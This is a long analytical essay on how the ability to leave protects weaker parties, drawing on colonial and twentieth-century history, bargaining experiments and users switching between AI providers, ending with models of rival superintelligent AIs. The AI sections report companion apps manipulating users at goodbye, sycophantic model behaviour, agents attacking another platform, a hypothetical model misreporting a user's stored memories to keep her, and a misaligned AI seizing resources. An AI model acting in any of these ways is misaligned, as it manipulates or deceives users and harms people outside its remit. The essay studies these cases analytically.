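Before 1763, many Native nations in eastern North America could choose between France and Britain without leaving home, by shifting their trade and military support. In 1701 the Iroquois made peace with the French while keeping their ties to the English, and for decades they obtained presents and concessions from both. Around the Great Lakes, the French gave their allies regular presents, supplied gunpowder and helped to settle quarrels. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White argued that neither the French nor their Native allies could get their way there by force, so they worked out shared customs for trade, diplomacy and even murder cases.

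Britain conquered Canada in 1760, and France formally gave up its mainland territory in the peace settlement of 1763. By then Jeffrey Amherst, the British commander, had cut back presents, which he regarded as bribes, and restricted the supply of gunpowder to Native nations. In May 1763 the Odawa leader Pontiac attacked Detroit, and within weeks Native forces had captured eight other British forts. Britain restored much of the old diplomacy over the next few years. It also forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, although many ignored the ban.

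Native nations partly recovered by war what they had lost when France withdrew. In White's account, British officials gradually took over the role of the French, and the accommodation collapsed only after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped supporting its Native allies against the United States. This timing supports the idea that rivalry between powers protected Native nations, because their terms worsened when France left and again when Britain ended its support.

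Later historians have questioned how much the Europeans contributed. In *Masters of Empire* (2015), Michael McDonnell argues that the Odawa at the straits between Lakes Huron and Michigan were powerful in their own right because of their numbers, family ties and control of the route, and often drew the empires into their own plans. If he is right, the French treated them well partly because they were dangerous, not just because they could turn to Britain. The war of 1763 supports this view, since the forts fell after the French had surrendered. Amherst's cuts are better evidence that having a second buyer mattered. The two explanations are compatible, because being able to fight improves a nation's disagreement point, while having a choice of allies improves its outside option. The Odawa's ability to fight lasted for a while after the French withdrew.

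### Spain offers freedom to Britain's slaves

A power can also accept people fleeing a rival in order to hurt that rival. In 1693 the king of Spain promised freedom to people who escaped slavery in English Carolina, reached Florida and became Catholics. Slavery remained legal in Florida. Spain wanted to weaken the English colony and needed soldiers to defend its own.

The promise was not reliable at first. Francisco Menéndez, who had escaped from Carolina, spent years enslaved in St Augustine and petitioned repeatedly for the freedom he was due. In 1738 a new governor granted it to him and others. Menéndez had reached Florida through exit, but he needed voice to get the freedom he had been promised. The governor also founded Fort Mose, a fortified settlement of free black people just north of the town, where Menéndez commanded the militia. Its residents stood between St Augustine and any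 British attack, and in 1740 the militia helped to drive one back.

In South Carolina, the chance to escape to Florida mostly led to tighter control. In September 1739 a group of enslaved people revolted near the Stono River and marched towards Florida, but colonists caught and killed most of them. The slave code that the colony passed the next year restricted movement, gatherings and learning to write. It also limited the working day to 14 or 15 hours, depending on the season. Fear of losing people, or of another revolt, may have led to both this small protection and the much heavier restrictions.

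The settlement of 1763 closed this exit too. Spain gave Florida to Britain, and the people of Fort Mose left for Cuba. Spain regained Florida twenty years later and again sheltered fugitives, but it ended the policy in 1790 under pressure from the United States, whose goodwill by then mattered more to it than the fugitives did.

### No country wants the refugees at Évian

In the summer of 1938 the German government wanted Jews to leave. It had taken away their citizenship and most of their livelihoods, and after annexing Austria in March it drove them out brutally. It also took most of their property through taxes and currency rules as they left. They were in much the same position as Montesquieu's medieval merchants.

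President Roosevelt called a conference on the refugees, and 32 countries met at Évian, in France, in July 1938. The American invitation had promised that no country would have to change its immigration laws. Many delegates expressed sympathy but explained why their countries could do little. The Dominican Republic offered to take up to 100,000 people but eventually settled only several hundred. Switzerland, which had helped to pioneer asylum a century earlier, wanted to identify Jewish refugees at its border. That October, after negotiations with the Swiss, Germany began stamping German Jews' passports with a J.

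The conference confirmed existing barriers more than it created new ones. Britain still admitted about 10,000 children after the pogrom of November 1938, and more than half of Germany's Jews had emigrated by the time war broke out. But many had gone to countries that Germany later invaded, and in October 1941 Germany banned Jewish emigration.

More open borders could have saved a great many lives, but they would probably not have made the German government treat Jews better, because it did not regard their departure as a loss. Exit could protect Jews only by giving them refuge, which depended entirely on governments that saw no benefit in admitting refugees without money.

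### East Germans leave and protest together

East Germans already spoke West Germany's language, and West Germany treated them as its own citizens, so anyone who got across the border had a right to stay. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, many simply by travelling to West Berlin. In August 1961 the East German government built the Berlin Wall, and border guards afterwards shot people who tried to cross.

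The Wall did not block the longer route through Hungary, so East Germany relied on a 1969 agreement under which Hungary would not let East Germans cross to the West. Hungary suspended the agreement in September 1989, and tens of thousands of people left within weeks. Protests grew at the same time. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to leave, and others replied that they were staying. About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October, and the police and army did not attack them. The government opened the border a month later.

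In 1978 Hirschman treated East German emigration mainly as a threat against which the state defended itself. In a 1993 essay on the fate of the German Democratic Republic, he revised his account of how exit and voice combine. He had usually pictured them as a seesaw, with more exit meaning less voice. This was roughly right for most of East Germany's history, since the people most likely to protest were often already in the West. In 1989, however, so many people left, and so visibly, that leaving was no longer just a private decision. The departures exposed the government's weakness, as Gehlbach also suggests, and alarmed people who wanted to stay, leading them to demand reform.

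Hirschman's revision explains the autumn of 1989 better than the seesaw model does, but it describes only a few exceptional weeks. For the previous 28 years, the East German government had blocked most exit while also suppressing most voice. The first change came from another state, when Hungary decided to stop helping East Germany block exit.

### Who had the least protection

| Cause | Case | Effect |
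|---|---|---|
| Barrier to leaving | Russian law code, 1649 | Peasants who could once leave each autumn became permanently returnable |
| Agreement among rulers | Carlsbad Decrees, 1819 | Dismissed teachers lost access to public posts throughout the Confederation |
| Loss of a rival | French withdrawal, 1760–1763 | Britain cut presents and gunpowder, then restored much of the old diplomacy after a war |
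| Refusal of entry | Évian conference, 1938 | Most countries kept their limits on refugees whom Germany was driving out |
| Door opened by a rival | Spanish Florida, 1693–1763 | Some fugitives gained freedom, while Carolina tightened control over those who remained |
| Door reopened by an ally | Hungary, 1989 | Mass departures and protests together brought down East Germany's border regime |

People tied to land had the least chance to leave, in Russia because they were valuable to landlords. People whose skills were not in demand could sometimes leave but had little to bargain with when they arrived. Frederick William turned away unskilled Huguenots within months of inviting them, while the Grimms could expect an invitation from a king. People whom no power would admit were the worst off. Some of the Jewish refugees of 1938 were doctors and lawyers, but their skills helped them little without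 a visa.

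## Laboratory and field experiments on exit

When France withdrew from North America, Native nations lost a trading partner and a military ally at the same time, so historians can't separate the effects of the two losses. An experimenter can give some people a second possible partner, give others only one, and keep everything else the same. Sociologists and economists have done this for decades, mostly with students dividing small sums of money. Their results strongly support the exit argument's claim that people with a better outside option get better terms. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the stronger party can ignore the rules.

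### Three people in a line

In sociology, an exchange network is a set of people who can each trade only with certain others. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016), a review of the experiments, describes the usual method. The experimenter randomly assigns people to positions, which they keep throughout. In each round, linked people exchange offers about how to divide a fixed sum, and a pair that doesn't agree before time runs out gets nothing.

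Suppose Ben can deal with either Ann or Carla, but they can deal only with him. Each pair has 24 points to divide, and Ben can make only one deal per round. In the first round he splits the points equally with Ann, and Carla gets nothing. In the next round Carla offers him 14. Ann has to offer 15 to win him back, and the bidding can continue until Ben gets nearly everything.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that this is the only stable outcome. An outcome is stable if no linked pair could both do better by dealing with each other instead. Carla has no deal, so she gets 0. If Ben got less than 24, he and Carla could make a deal that was better for both of them. Ben must therefore get all 24, which leaves Ann with 0 even though she has a deal.

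Most theories of exchange networks assume that people reach such outcomes by trial and error, raising their demands when they keep making deals and lowering them when they keep missing out (Skvoretz and Zhang 1997, *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks*). In practice, the results are less extreme than in the proof. In *Lines of Power in Exchange Networks*, Luca, Younts and colleagues studied lines of various lengths and found that the positions ranked strongest in theory took about 70% or more of the points. In Ben's case that would be about 17 of the 24.

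Ben is strong because Ann and Carla have no other partners. Having two partners would not be enough by itself. Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton measured this advantage with an index in *Power Relations in Exchange Networks* (1988). The index takes the number of separate paths of odd length that lead away from a position and subtracts the number of even length. Ben has two paths of length one and none of length two, so he scores 2. Ann has one of each and scores 0.

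Adding Dev and Eva after Carla makes a line of five. Ben still scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and so does Dev. Carla is now in the middle with two partners, just as Ben was in the shorter line, but her score is 2 − 2 = 0. Ben can always turn to Ann and Dev can always turn to Eva, so neither needs to bid for Carla. A person choosing between two powers may likewise gain very little if each can easily replace her with someone who has no alternative.

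Extra partners may not add much for someone who is already strong. An influential model from 1995 gave an additional advantage to positions with more partners, and the paper that proposed it reported that it predicted results best. Emanuelson later tested that assumption directly and reported in *Current Research in Social Psychology* that he found no support for it. A simpler model that ignored the number of partners predicted the results more precisely.

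The value of what a partner offers also matters. In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), Karen Cook and Richard Emerson gave everyone in a four-person network the same number of partners but varied how much each exchange was worth. Differences in earnings shrank to a very low level when all exchanges were equally valuable. But when exchanges with one person were worth more than the rest, that person kept earning more, even though the others had just as many alternatives. Cook and Emerson also found that concern for fairness and attachment to a regular partner kept people from using all their power.

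Nearly all of this research uses binding agreements. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared binding agreements with exchanges in which people do each other favours without knowing whether they will be returned. The researchers predicted that people with alternatives would use their power less when exchanging favours, and the experiment partly supported this. Much of what a subject gets from a ruler, or might get from an AI, comes without a binding agreement, so results from binding agreements may overstate how much alternatives help.

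### When the two ends combine

Ann and Carla could do much better by refusing to bid against each other. Suppose Ben has been taking 22 points per round, leaving 2 for whichever of them makes the deal. If they take turns making the deal, each averages 1 point per round. If they bargain as a pair, win half the points and split them equally, each gets 6 and Ben's share falls to 12.

Cook and Gillmore (1984) tested whether weaker people would form coalitions in three-person networks where some exchanges were worth more than others. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, the two weaker people did so when they had the opportunity. The coalition and the stronger person then divided the profits almost equally. Coalitions were more likely when power was more unequal.

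In these experiments, the weak people at the ends of the line combined against the strong person in the middle. In protection by exit, the person who needs protection would be in the middle and the rival rulers or AIs would be at the ends, so the same coalition would be collusion between the rivals. The link between imbalance and coalitions is discouraging because it suggests that the more a person gains from the rivalry, the more reason the rivals have to end it.

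A coalition can break down when one member makes a separate deal. Ben can offer Ann 8 points, which beats her 6 and leaves him 16 instead of 12. Carla would get nothing, so she would start bidding again. A coalition therefore needs a way to stop its members from making separate deals, such as the rules that punished Russian landlords for taking in each other's peasants. In some networks, members also gain nothing by combining. *The Structural Embeddedness of Collective Goods* predicted in which networks the weaker members would gain from acting together, and by how much, and new experiments strongly supported the predictions.

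### Adding one rival to a bargain

Economists have studied the same question with the ultimatum game. One person, the proposer, offers a share of a sum of money to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. In experiments, proposers usually offer close to half, because responders often reject low offers.

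In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991), Alvin Roth and colleagues compared this game with one in which nine proposers competed. The highest offer in that game soon approached the whole sum in all four cities. But few people have as many as nine governments competing for them.

In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) tested the effect of adding as few as one competitor. They had 238 students in Zurich divide 100 units in each of 20 rounds, with randomly chosen partners each time. Some groups had one proposer and one responder. Others had two proposers and one responder, or one proposer and either two or five responders. If several responders accepted the same offer, the computer randomly picked one to receive it.

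| Players | Offer predicted for selfish, rational players | Mean accepted offer, all rounds | Mean accepted offer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 0–1 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Two proposers, one responder | 98–100 | 70.3 | 77.8 |
| One proposer, two responders | 0–1 | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | 0–1 | 16.2 | 13.8 |

The groups with two proposers resemble a weak party with two powers to choose from. By the last round, a second proposer had nearly doubled what the responder got. The proposers still kept about 22 units, though standard theory predicts they would bid almost everything away. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute this to ordinary mistakes. A proposer who expects his rival to keep a sizeable share has no need to offer 98, and the rival reasons the same way. The most profitable offers were 65 and 70.

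Competition among responders had about as strong an effect in the other direction. A lone responder can punish a stingy proposer by refusing, and responders in the basic game rejected every offer below 10. With two responders, one person's refusal costs the proposer nothing if the other accepts. If half of all responders would reject an offer of 20, a proposer who offers 20 has a 50% chance of getting nothing when facing one responder, but only about a 3% chance when facing five.

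Responders also became less willing to refuse. Controlling for the size of the offer, a responder was 27 percentage points less likely to reject it when there were two responders than when there was one, and 53 points less likely when there were five. Fischbacher and colleagues attribute this to what responders expected from each other. Someone who cares about fairness may give up 20 units to stop a proposer from keeping 80, but has no reason to give them up if another responder will take the offer anyway.

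Refusing to deal therefore protects people only if others won't take their place. If an AI needed one technician and five could do the work, each would have about as little bargaining power as the five responders in Zurich. They would need to agree in advance to refuse together, which is a form of voice.

Competition matters less when a worker can decide how hard to work after accepting the job. Fischbacher and colleagues cite experiments in which employers kept paying high wages even when workers competed for jobs, because workers who felt unfairly treated could work less hard. Adding a rival employer there should also change wages less than adding a rival proposer changes offers in the ultimatum game. Kant's citizen, who stays at home but produces less, has the same sort of protection.

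### Games that players can leave

In the ultimatum game, the responder sees the offers before choosing between them. In other games, people must decide whether to stay with a partner before they know how that partner will behave. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma with an option to leave. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Either player can instead leave and collect 2.

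A player who plans to cooperate should stay only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate, while a player who plans to defect should stay even if that chance is only one in four. If people acted in their own interest and had the same expectations, cooperators would tend to leave first, and the group would lose the people it most needed.

*Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984), by John Orbell, Peregrine Schwartz-Shea and Randy Simmons, found that they did not. Cooperators often stayed even when leaving would have paid them better, apparently out of the same concern for the group that had led them to cooperate. This is close to what Hirschman called loyalty, and a ruler could exploit it.

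Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton ran computer simulations of repeated games with an exit option in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (1992). One program always cooperated and left any partner that defected. It did well against more opportunistic programs without retaliating. The strategy is appealing because a weak player needs only to notice bad treatment and leave, but it depends on finding a better partner next time.

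People can also leave one set of rules for another. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied this with 84 participants in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between two communities and decided how many of 20 tokens to give to their community's common fund. The experimenters increased each fund by 60% and divided it equally among the members. Everyone benefited when everyone gave, but each person earned more by keeping their own tokens and taking a share of what others gave. In one community, members could spend tokens to punish or reward each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

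At first, only about a third of participants chose the community with punishment. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other community had collapsed.

The result gives some support to Tiebout's idea that people reveal what they want by moving. It also shows that people who are free to leave don't always seek the weakest authority, and may prefer rules that protect them from their neighbours. But neither community had a ruler. The members held the power to punish, and nobody profited from raising taxes or keeping people in, so the experiment doesn't show that free movement restrains a powerful ruler.

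### What the experimenter takes care of

The rules in these experiments provide much of the protection that courts and borders provide elsewhere. In Zurich, the computer paid every responder exactly the amount in the accepted offer. A proposer couldn't take the money without consent, hide the other proposer's offer or punish a responder for preferring it. Proposers also couldn't talk to each other, and regular changes of partner made it hard for them to collude.

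The stakes were also small. In the games with two proposers, 100 units were worth 3.60 Swiss francs, or about three dollars. This probably doesn't undermine the basic finding, since fairness has also affected bargaining in experiments with fairly high stakes. But the experiments can't show how people would respond to losing a home or a family.

A proposer whose offer failed got nothing, so he depended completely on the responder. For an AI with an independence of 0.95, the same 78% share would apply to only 5 of the 100 units, which comes to about 4 units.

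Finally, the players were students bargaining with other students. Nobody could reliably predict what the other side would accept, or persuade a responder that the better offer was a trap. Experiments with AI agents can test some of these possibilities, which the human experiments leave out almost entirely.

### Clients of the cleaner fish

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small coral reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, which biologists call its clients. But it prefers to eat the protective mucus on their skin. This harms the client, which often jolts when bitten. Nobody on the reef enforces rules against this, so the client needs its own way to keep the cleaner eating parasites.

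The biologist Redouan Bshary and his colleagues compared client fish whose ranges included several cleaner fish with clients whose small territories contained only one. When both kinds of client were waiting, cleaners usually served the roaming ones first. If a cleaner ignored or bit a roaming client, the client tended to visit a different cleaner next. A confined client had to wait its turn, and when bitten it often chased the cleaner, which then tended to treat it better the next time.

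The two groups mostly belonged to different species, which weakens this comparison. Roaming fish are often larger and may carry more parasites, so a cleaner might serve them first simply because they provide a better meal.

Bshary and Alexandra Grutter studied this problem in a laboratory experiment, *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (2005). They replaced the clients with plastic plates holding prawn, which cleaners preferred, and fish flakes. When a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters either moved the plate away, as if the client were leaving, or chased the cleaner with it. Cleaners learned from either response to eat more flakes.

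Predatory clients have a stronger means of control because they can eat the cleaner fish, and cleaners rarely cheat them. Confined clients that eat only plants or plankton can't eat the cleaner or go elsewhere, but they can chase it, since it is smaller than they are.

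## Switching between AI systems today

A user dissatisfied with ChatGPT in late 2026 can switch to Claude, Gemini or Grok the same afternoon, often for free. How much this protects her depends on what she loses by switching and on whether losing her would lead the company to change what it does.

### How good the alternatives are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to Epoch figures reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest stay since GPT-4's was just over three months.

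So no company can count on being indispensable for long, though these figures are for models, and some of the 17 changes may have been a company replacing its own leading model. The leaders also share a government. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. A heretic gained little from having ten states nearby if all ten took their doctrine from the same church. Similarly, a user who dislikes one American company can switch to several others, but if American law forbade all of them to serve her, she would have to settle for a model behind the frontier.

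### Models that people can keep

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, so open models were not catching up.

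Open models may still be good enough for a lot of work. In the industry newsletter *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025. But they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open models of 2026, can handle many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

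A user can leave an AI company by subscribing to a rival or by running a downloaded model on her own computer. The rival can also raise prices, change the model or close her account, so subscribing to it is like moving from one ruler to another. Running a downloaded model is more like a worker leaving for free land. Her copy stays as it is for as long as she wants it, even if every AI company agrees on the same terms.

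This option can limit what companies charge people who never use it. Suppose a closed model is worth 100 a month to a programmer. An open model is worth 80 to her and costs 15 to run, which leaves her 65, and adapting her tools to it would cost the equivalent of another 10 a month. The closed provider can charge up to 45 before she gains by leaving. If open models fall further behind and are worth only 60 to her, the limit rises to 65. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

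Open models have drawbacks, however. The largest ones need several expensive AI chips, so most people who use them rent access from a hosting company. That company can shut them out, although another host can offer the same model. A downloaded copy doesn't improve, and users depend on the developer to release a newer one. If a model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, nobody can recall the copies, and other people can remove its safeguards.

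Governments can also restrict open models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives proposed banning Chinese AI models from federal systems and federal contract work, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which cites a CNBC report. The committees also concluded that the United States had no open model with the price and performance buyers wanted. If they are right, a wider ban would greatly weaken this outside option for American companies.

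### When users objected

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warmth, from ChatGPT's menu. Users complained, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, and said that paying subscribers could have it back. The model returned within a week.

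OpenAI clearly changed its conduct, and the timing leaves little doubt that users caused the change. OpenAI published no count of cancellations, so the number of users who left is unknown. The episode is therefore better evidence for voice than for exit, though complaints from monthly subscribers, who can cancel at any time, carry an obvious threat. OpenAI could easily tell subscribers from free users, so the subscribers' bargaining power did not get GPT-4o back for free users.

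The concession lasted six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If that percentage was of all users, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could select it, because most users could not. But too few people still wanted the model to make OpenAI keep it, and they could not keep it running themselves because OpenAI had never released the weights.

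It is also debatable whether bringing GPT-4o back protected its users. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered people too much. Companies that compete for users have a reason to give them what they enjoy, which can include a chatbot that agrees with them when it shouldn't.

The campaigns of early 2026 focused much more on leaving. A boycott called QuitGPT began over a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Donald Trump. It grew quickly after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work. Hours earlier, the government had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

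The next day, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of Claude rose by 51%, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. These figures show that many people reacted, but not how many stopped using ChatGPT, because a person can delete the app and carry on in a browser, and a large percentage rise may start from a small number. The organisers claimed 1.5 million participants, including people who had only signed a pledge or shared a post. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost about one in 600 of the around 900 million weekly users it had at the time.

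On 2 March Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans but kept the contract. Employees at OpenAI and other AI companies were protesting over the same days, and OpenAI, which competes fiercely for researchers, may have worried more about the protests than about lost subscriptions. Nobody can say, therefore, how much the departing customers contributed to the change.

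The government, the biggest customer in this episode, stopped buying from Anthropic because of the same limits that brought the company new subscribers. Like the owners of movable wealth whom Hirschman described, it could withdraw a great deal of money by leaving.

### What a person loses by moving

A chatbot that has stored months of facts about a user's work, health and family gives her better answers than one that has stored none. In March 2026, when many ChatGPT users were looking for an alternative, Anthropic promoted a tool for moving these memories to Claude. The user pastes a prepared request into her old chatbot, which lists what it has stored about her, and then pastes the list into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini later that month, and also let people upload their old conversations. Companies benefit from making it easy for new users to join, so this part of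 switching is getting easier without any law requiring it.

European law also helps, though less than one might expect. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided to a company. Regulators interpret this as covering what a person typed but not what the company inferred from it, and inferences such as "gets anxious about money" may make up much of the useful part of a chatbot's memory. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to let customers start switching with at most two months' notice and normally to complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. Lawmakers wrote these switching rules mainly with business contracts in mind.

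For businesses and programmers, memory is often a smaller problem than the setup they have built around one provider. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, a newsletter piece (Popular AI, 2026), lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests and automated workflows among the things that may work only with one provider. An export file can't fully solve this, because someone still has to rebuild and test the connections. People who have learned how to phrase requests for one model also have to learn again with the next.

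Emotional attachment is harder still to transfer, and some companies exploit it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. In 37% of them, the app replied with a tactic such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the apps, designed for wellbeing, never did this, so the tactics are avoidable.

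The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones kept people engaged after their goodbye up to 14 times as much as an ordinary farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Ending a conversation is a much smaller step than leaving a company for good, though, and the manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on people noticing the manipulation, and a more persuasive system might keep them from noticing.

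### When the supplier leaves

A company can also withdraw from its customers. Cursor, a program for writing software, lets developers choose among several companies' models from a menu. A developer who changes models keeps her files and most of her habits, so switching takes very little effort. In August 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor for $60 billion.

Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and give it no future models. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. It acknowledged that developers, who had no part in that dispute, would be most affected.

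Most Cursor users would have managed without OpenAI's models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, as putting OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, although he had good reason to play down the loss. Developers could also have switched to another model on Cursor's menu or to Claude, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) calls a major alternative for coding. Those who preferred OpenAI's models could have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts, but Tom's Guide points out that this would not have worked for autocomplete or background agents.

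The law offered Cursor's developers little protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observes that Europe's switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. The developers had only the notice period in a contract between two companies.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline without giving a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the program Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later the companies announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models available, adds the more capable Astra, and includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and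 their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX wants OpenAI as a data-centre customer, as Anthropic already is. If the first guess is right, this was a mild case of a company holding back for fear of losing customers. If the second is right, it was a bargain between rivals that had little to do with the developers. The developers kept their models either way, but like the printers of Venice before 1547, they depended on relations between powers that they could not influence.

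Cursor may also offer fewer models for other reasons. UA.News reports that the company told the House committees it would look into phasing out Chinese open models, even though it had built one of its own models on one of them, Kimi K2.5. SpaceX says it remains committed to offering a choice of models, but it now owns both Cursor and one of the models Cursor offers.

### Agreements among developers

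On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety measures could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Within a week, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They claim that an agreement to improve their products more slowly than competition would require makes their subscriptions worth less, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

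The complaint relies on public statements, since the plaintiffs have no leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the central ones. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which bars rivals from agreeing not to compete. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, his policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Whether this amounts to an illegal agreement is for the court to decide. As this report uses the term, it would be collusion only if the companies agreed not to compete for their users.

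An agreement on minimum safety standards could help users, because exit works poorly when they can't see what they would be leaving over. Users noticed at once when GPT-4o disappeared, but they can't tell how thoroughly a company tests a model before releasing it. Suppose careful testing costs $10 per user. A company that skips it can charge $10 less, and well-informed shoppers who compare only price and quality will leave the careful company for the careless one. A minimum standard that applies to every company removes this advantage, and companies can still compete for users in every other way.

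Safety floors also protect people harmed by an AI system they don't use, who have no business to take elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face could not have prevented that by cancelling a subscription.

Joint terms are more dangerous. If the companies agreed on prices, on how long to keep conversations or on which lawful subjects their models may discuss, a user would face the same terms at every company. An agreement to refuse anyone whom another company had banned would be worse. It might begin as a sensible way to keep criminals from moving between services, but it would work like the Carlsbad agreement, under which a professor dismissed by one German state could not teach in any other. A person banned by mistake would then need a right of appeal, because she could no longer switch to another company.

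An agreement on pace falls in between. It delays better products, as the plaintiffs say, but it affects all users equally and leaves them free to switch. It could also suit the companies for reasons unrelated to safety, since each new generation of models costs more than the last. Legislators could limit the danger by setting the pace themselves, after a public debate in which users can take part.

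On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and proposed principles for a federal law, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic announced the delay as its own decision, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that kind of slowdown. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with a proposal to limit how far AI systems may surpass humans. The article's Chinese edition adds that OpenAI has also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law could still serve the largest companies if they wrote it, and critics accuse Anthropic of wanting that.

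### Whose loss it is

In all these cases, people decided how to respond. Altman restored GPT-4o and changed the Pentagon contract, and executives at OpenAI and SpaceX settled the dispute over Cursor. They run companies that need revenue, and they have often responded quickly, though they have usually done the most for paying customers.

None of this shows how an AI with goals of its own would respond to people leaving it. When users deleted ChatGPT in February, OpenAI stood to lose money, but the model lost nothing it is known to value and had no say in what the company did next. Departures may still influence which kinds of models companies build, but that works through the companies' choices. Today's systems also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they have almost no independence, and no customer has yet had to bargain with a highly independent system.

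A person who uses a memory-import tool to move from ChatGPT to Claude asks ChatGPT to write down everything it has stored about her. She can reasonably trust the list today, since any omissions would probably be ordinary mistakes. That could change if the system wanted to keep her, or wanted its rival to serve her badly, because it would have the most reason to mislead her just when she relied on it for an honest account.

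## Models of humans among rival superintelligent AIs

Three preprints from 2026 use mathematical models to study different aspects of how very capable AIs might treat people. They differ on how much people could gain from having several AIs to deal with, mostly because they make different assumptions about what an AI would still want from humans.

### Trade, steal or skim

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) describes a misaligned AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it gives no weight to their welfare. The blogger who shared an earlier version from November 2025 in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) complained that people who predict AI doom were not producing serious models of it.

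If a government can punish theft, and people lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI buys its zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then removes this protection, since a superintelligent AI could evade any penalty, and adds other AIs of equal strength nearby. Each AI can take whatever it likes from the people in its own area but can't rob its rivals.

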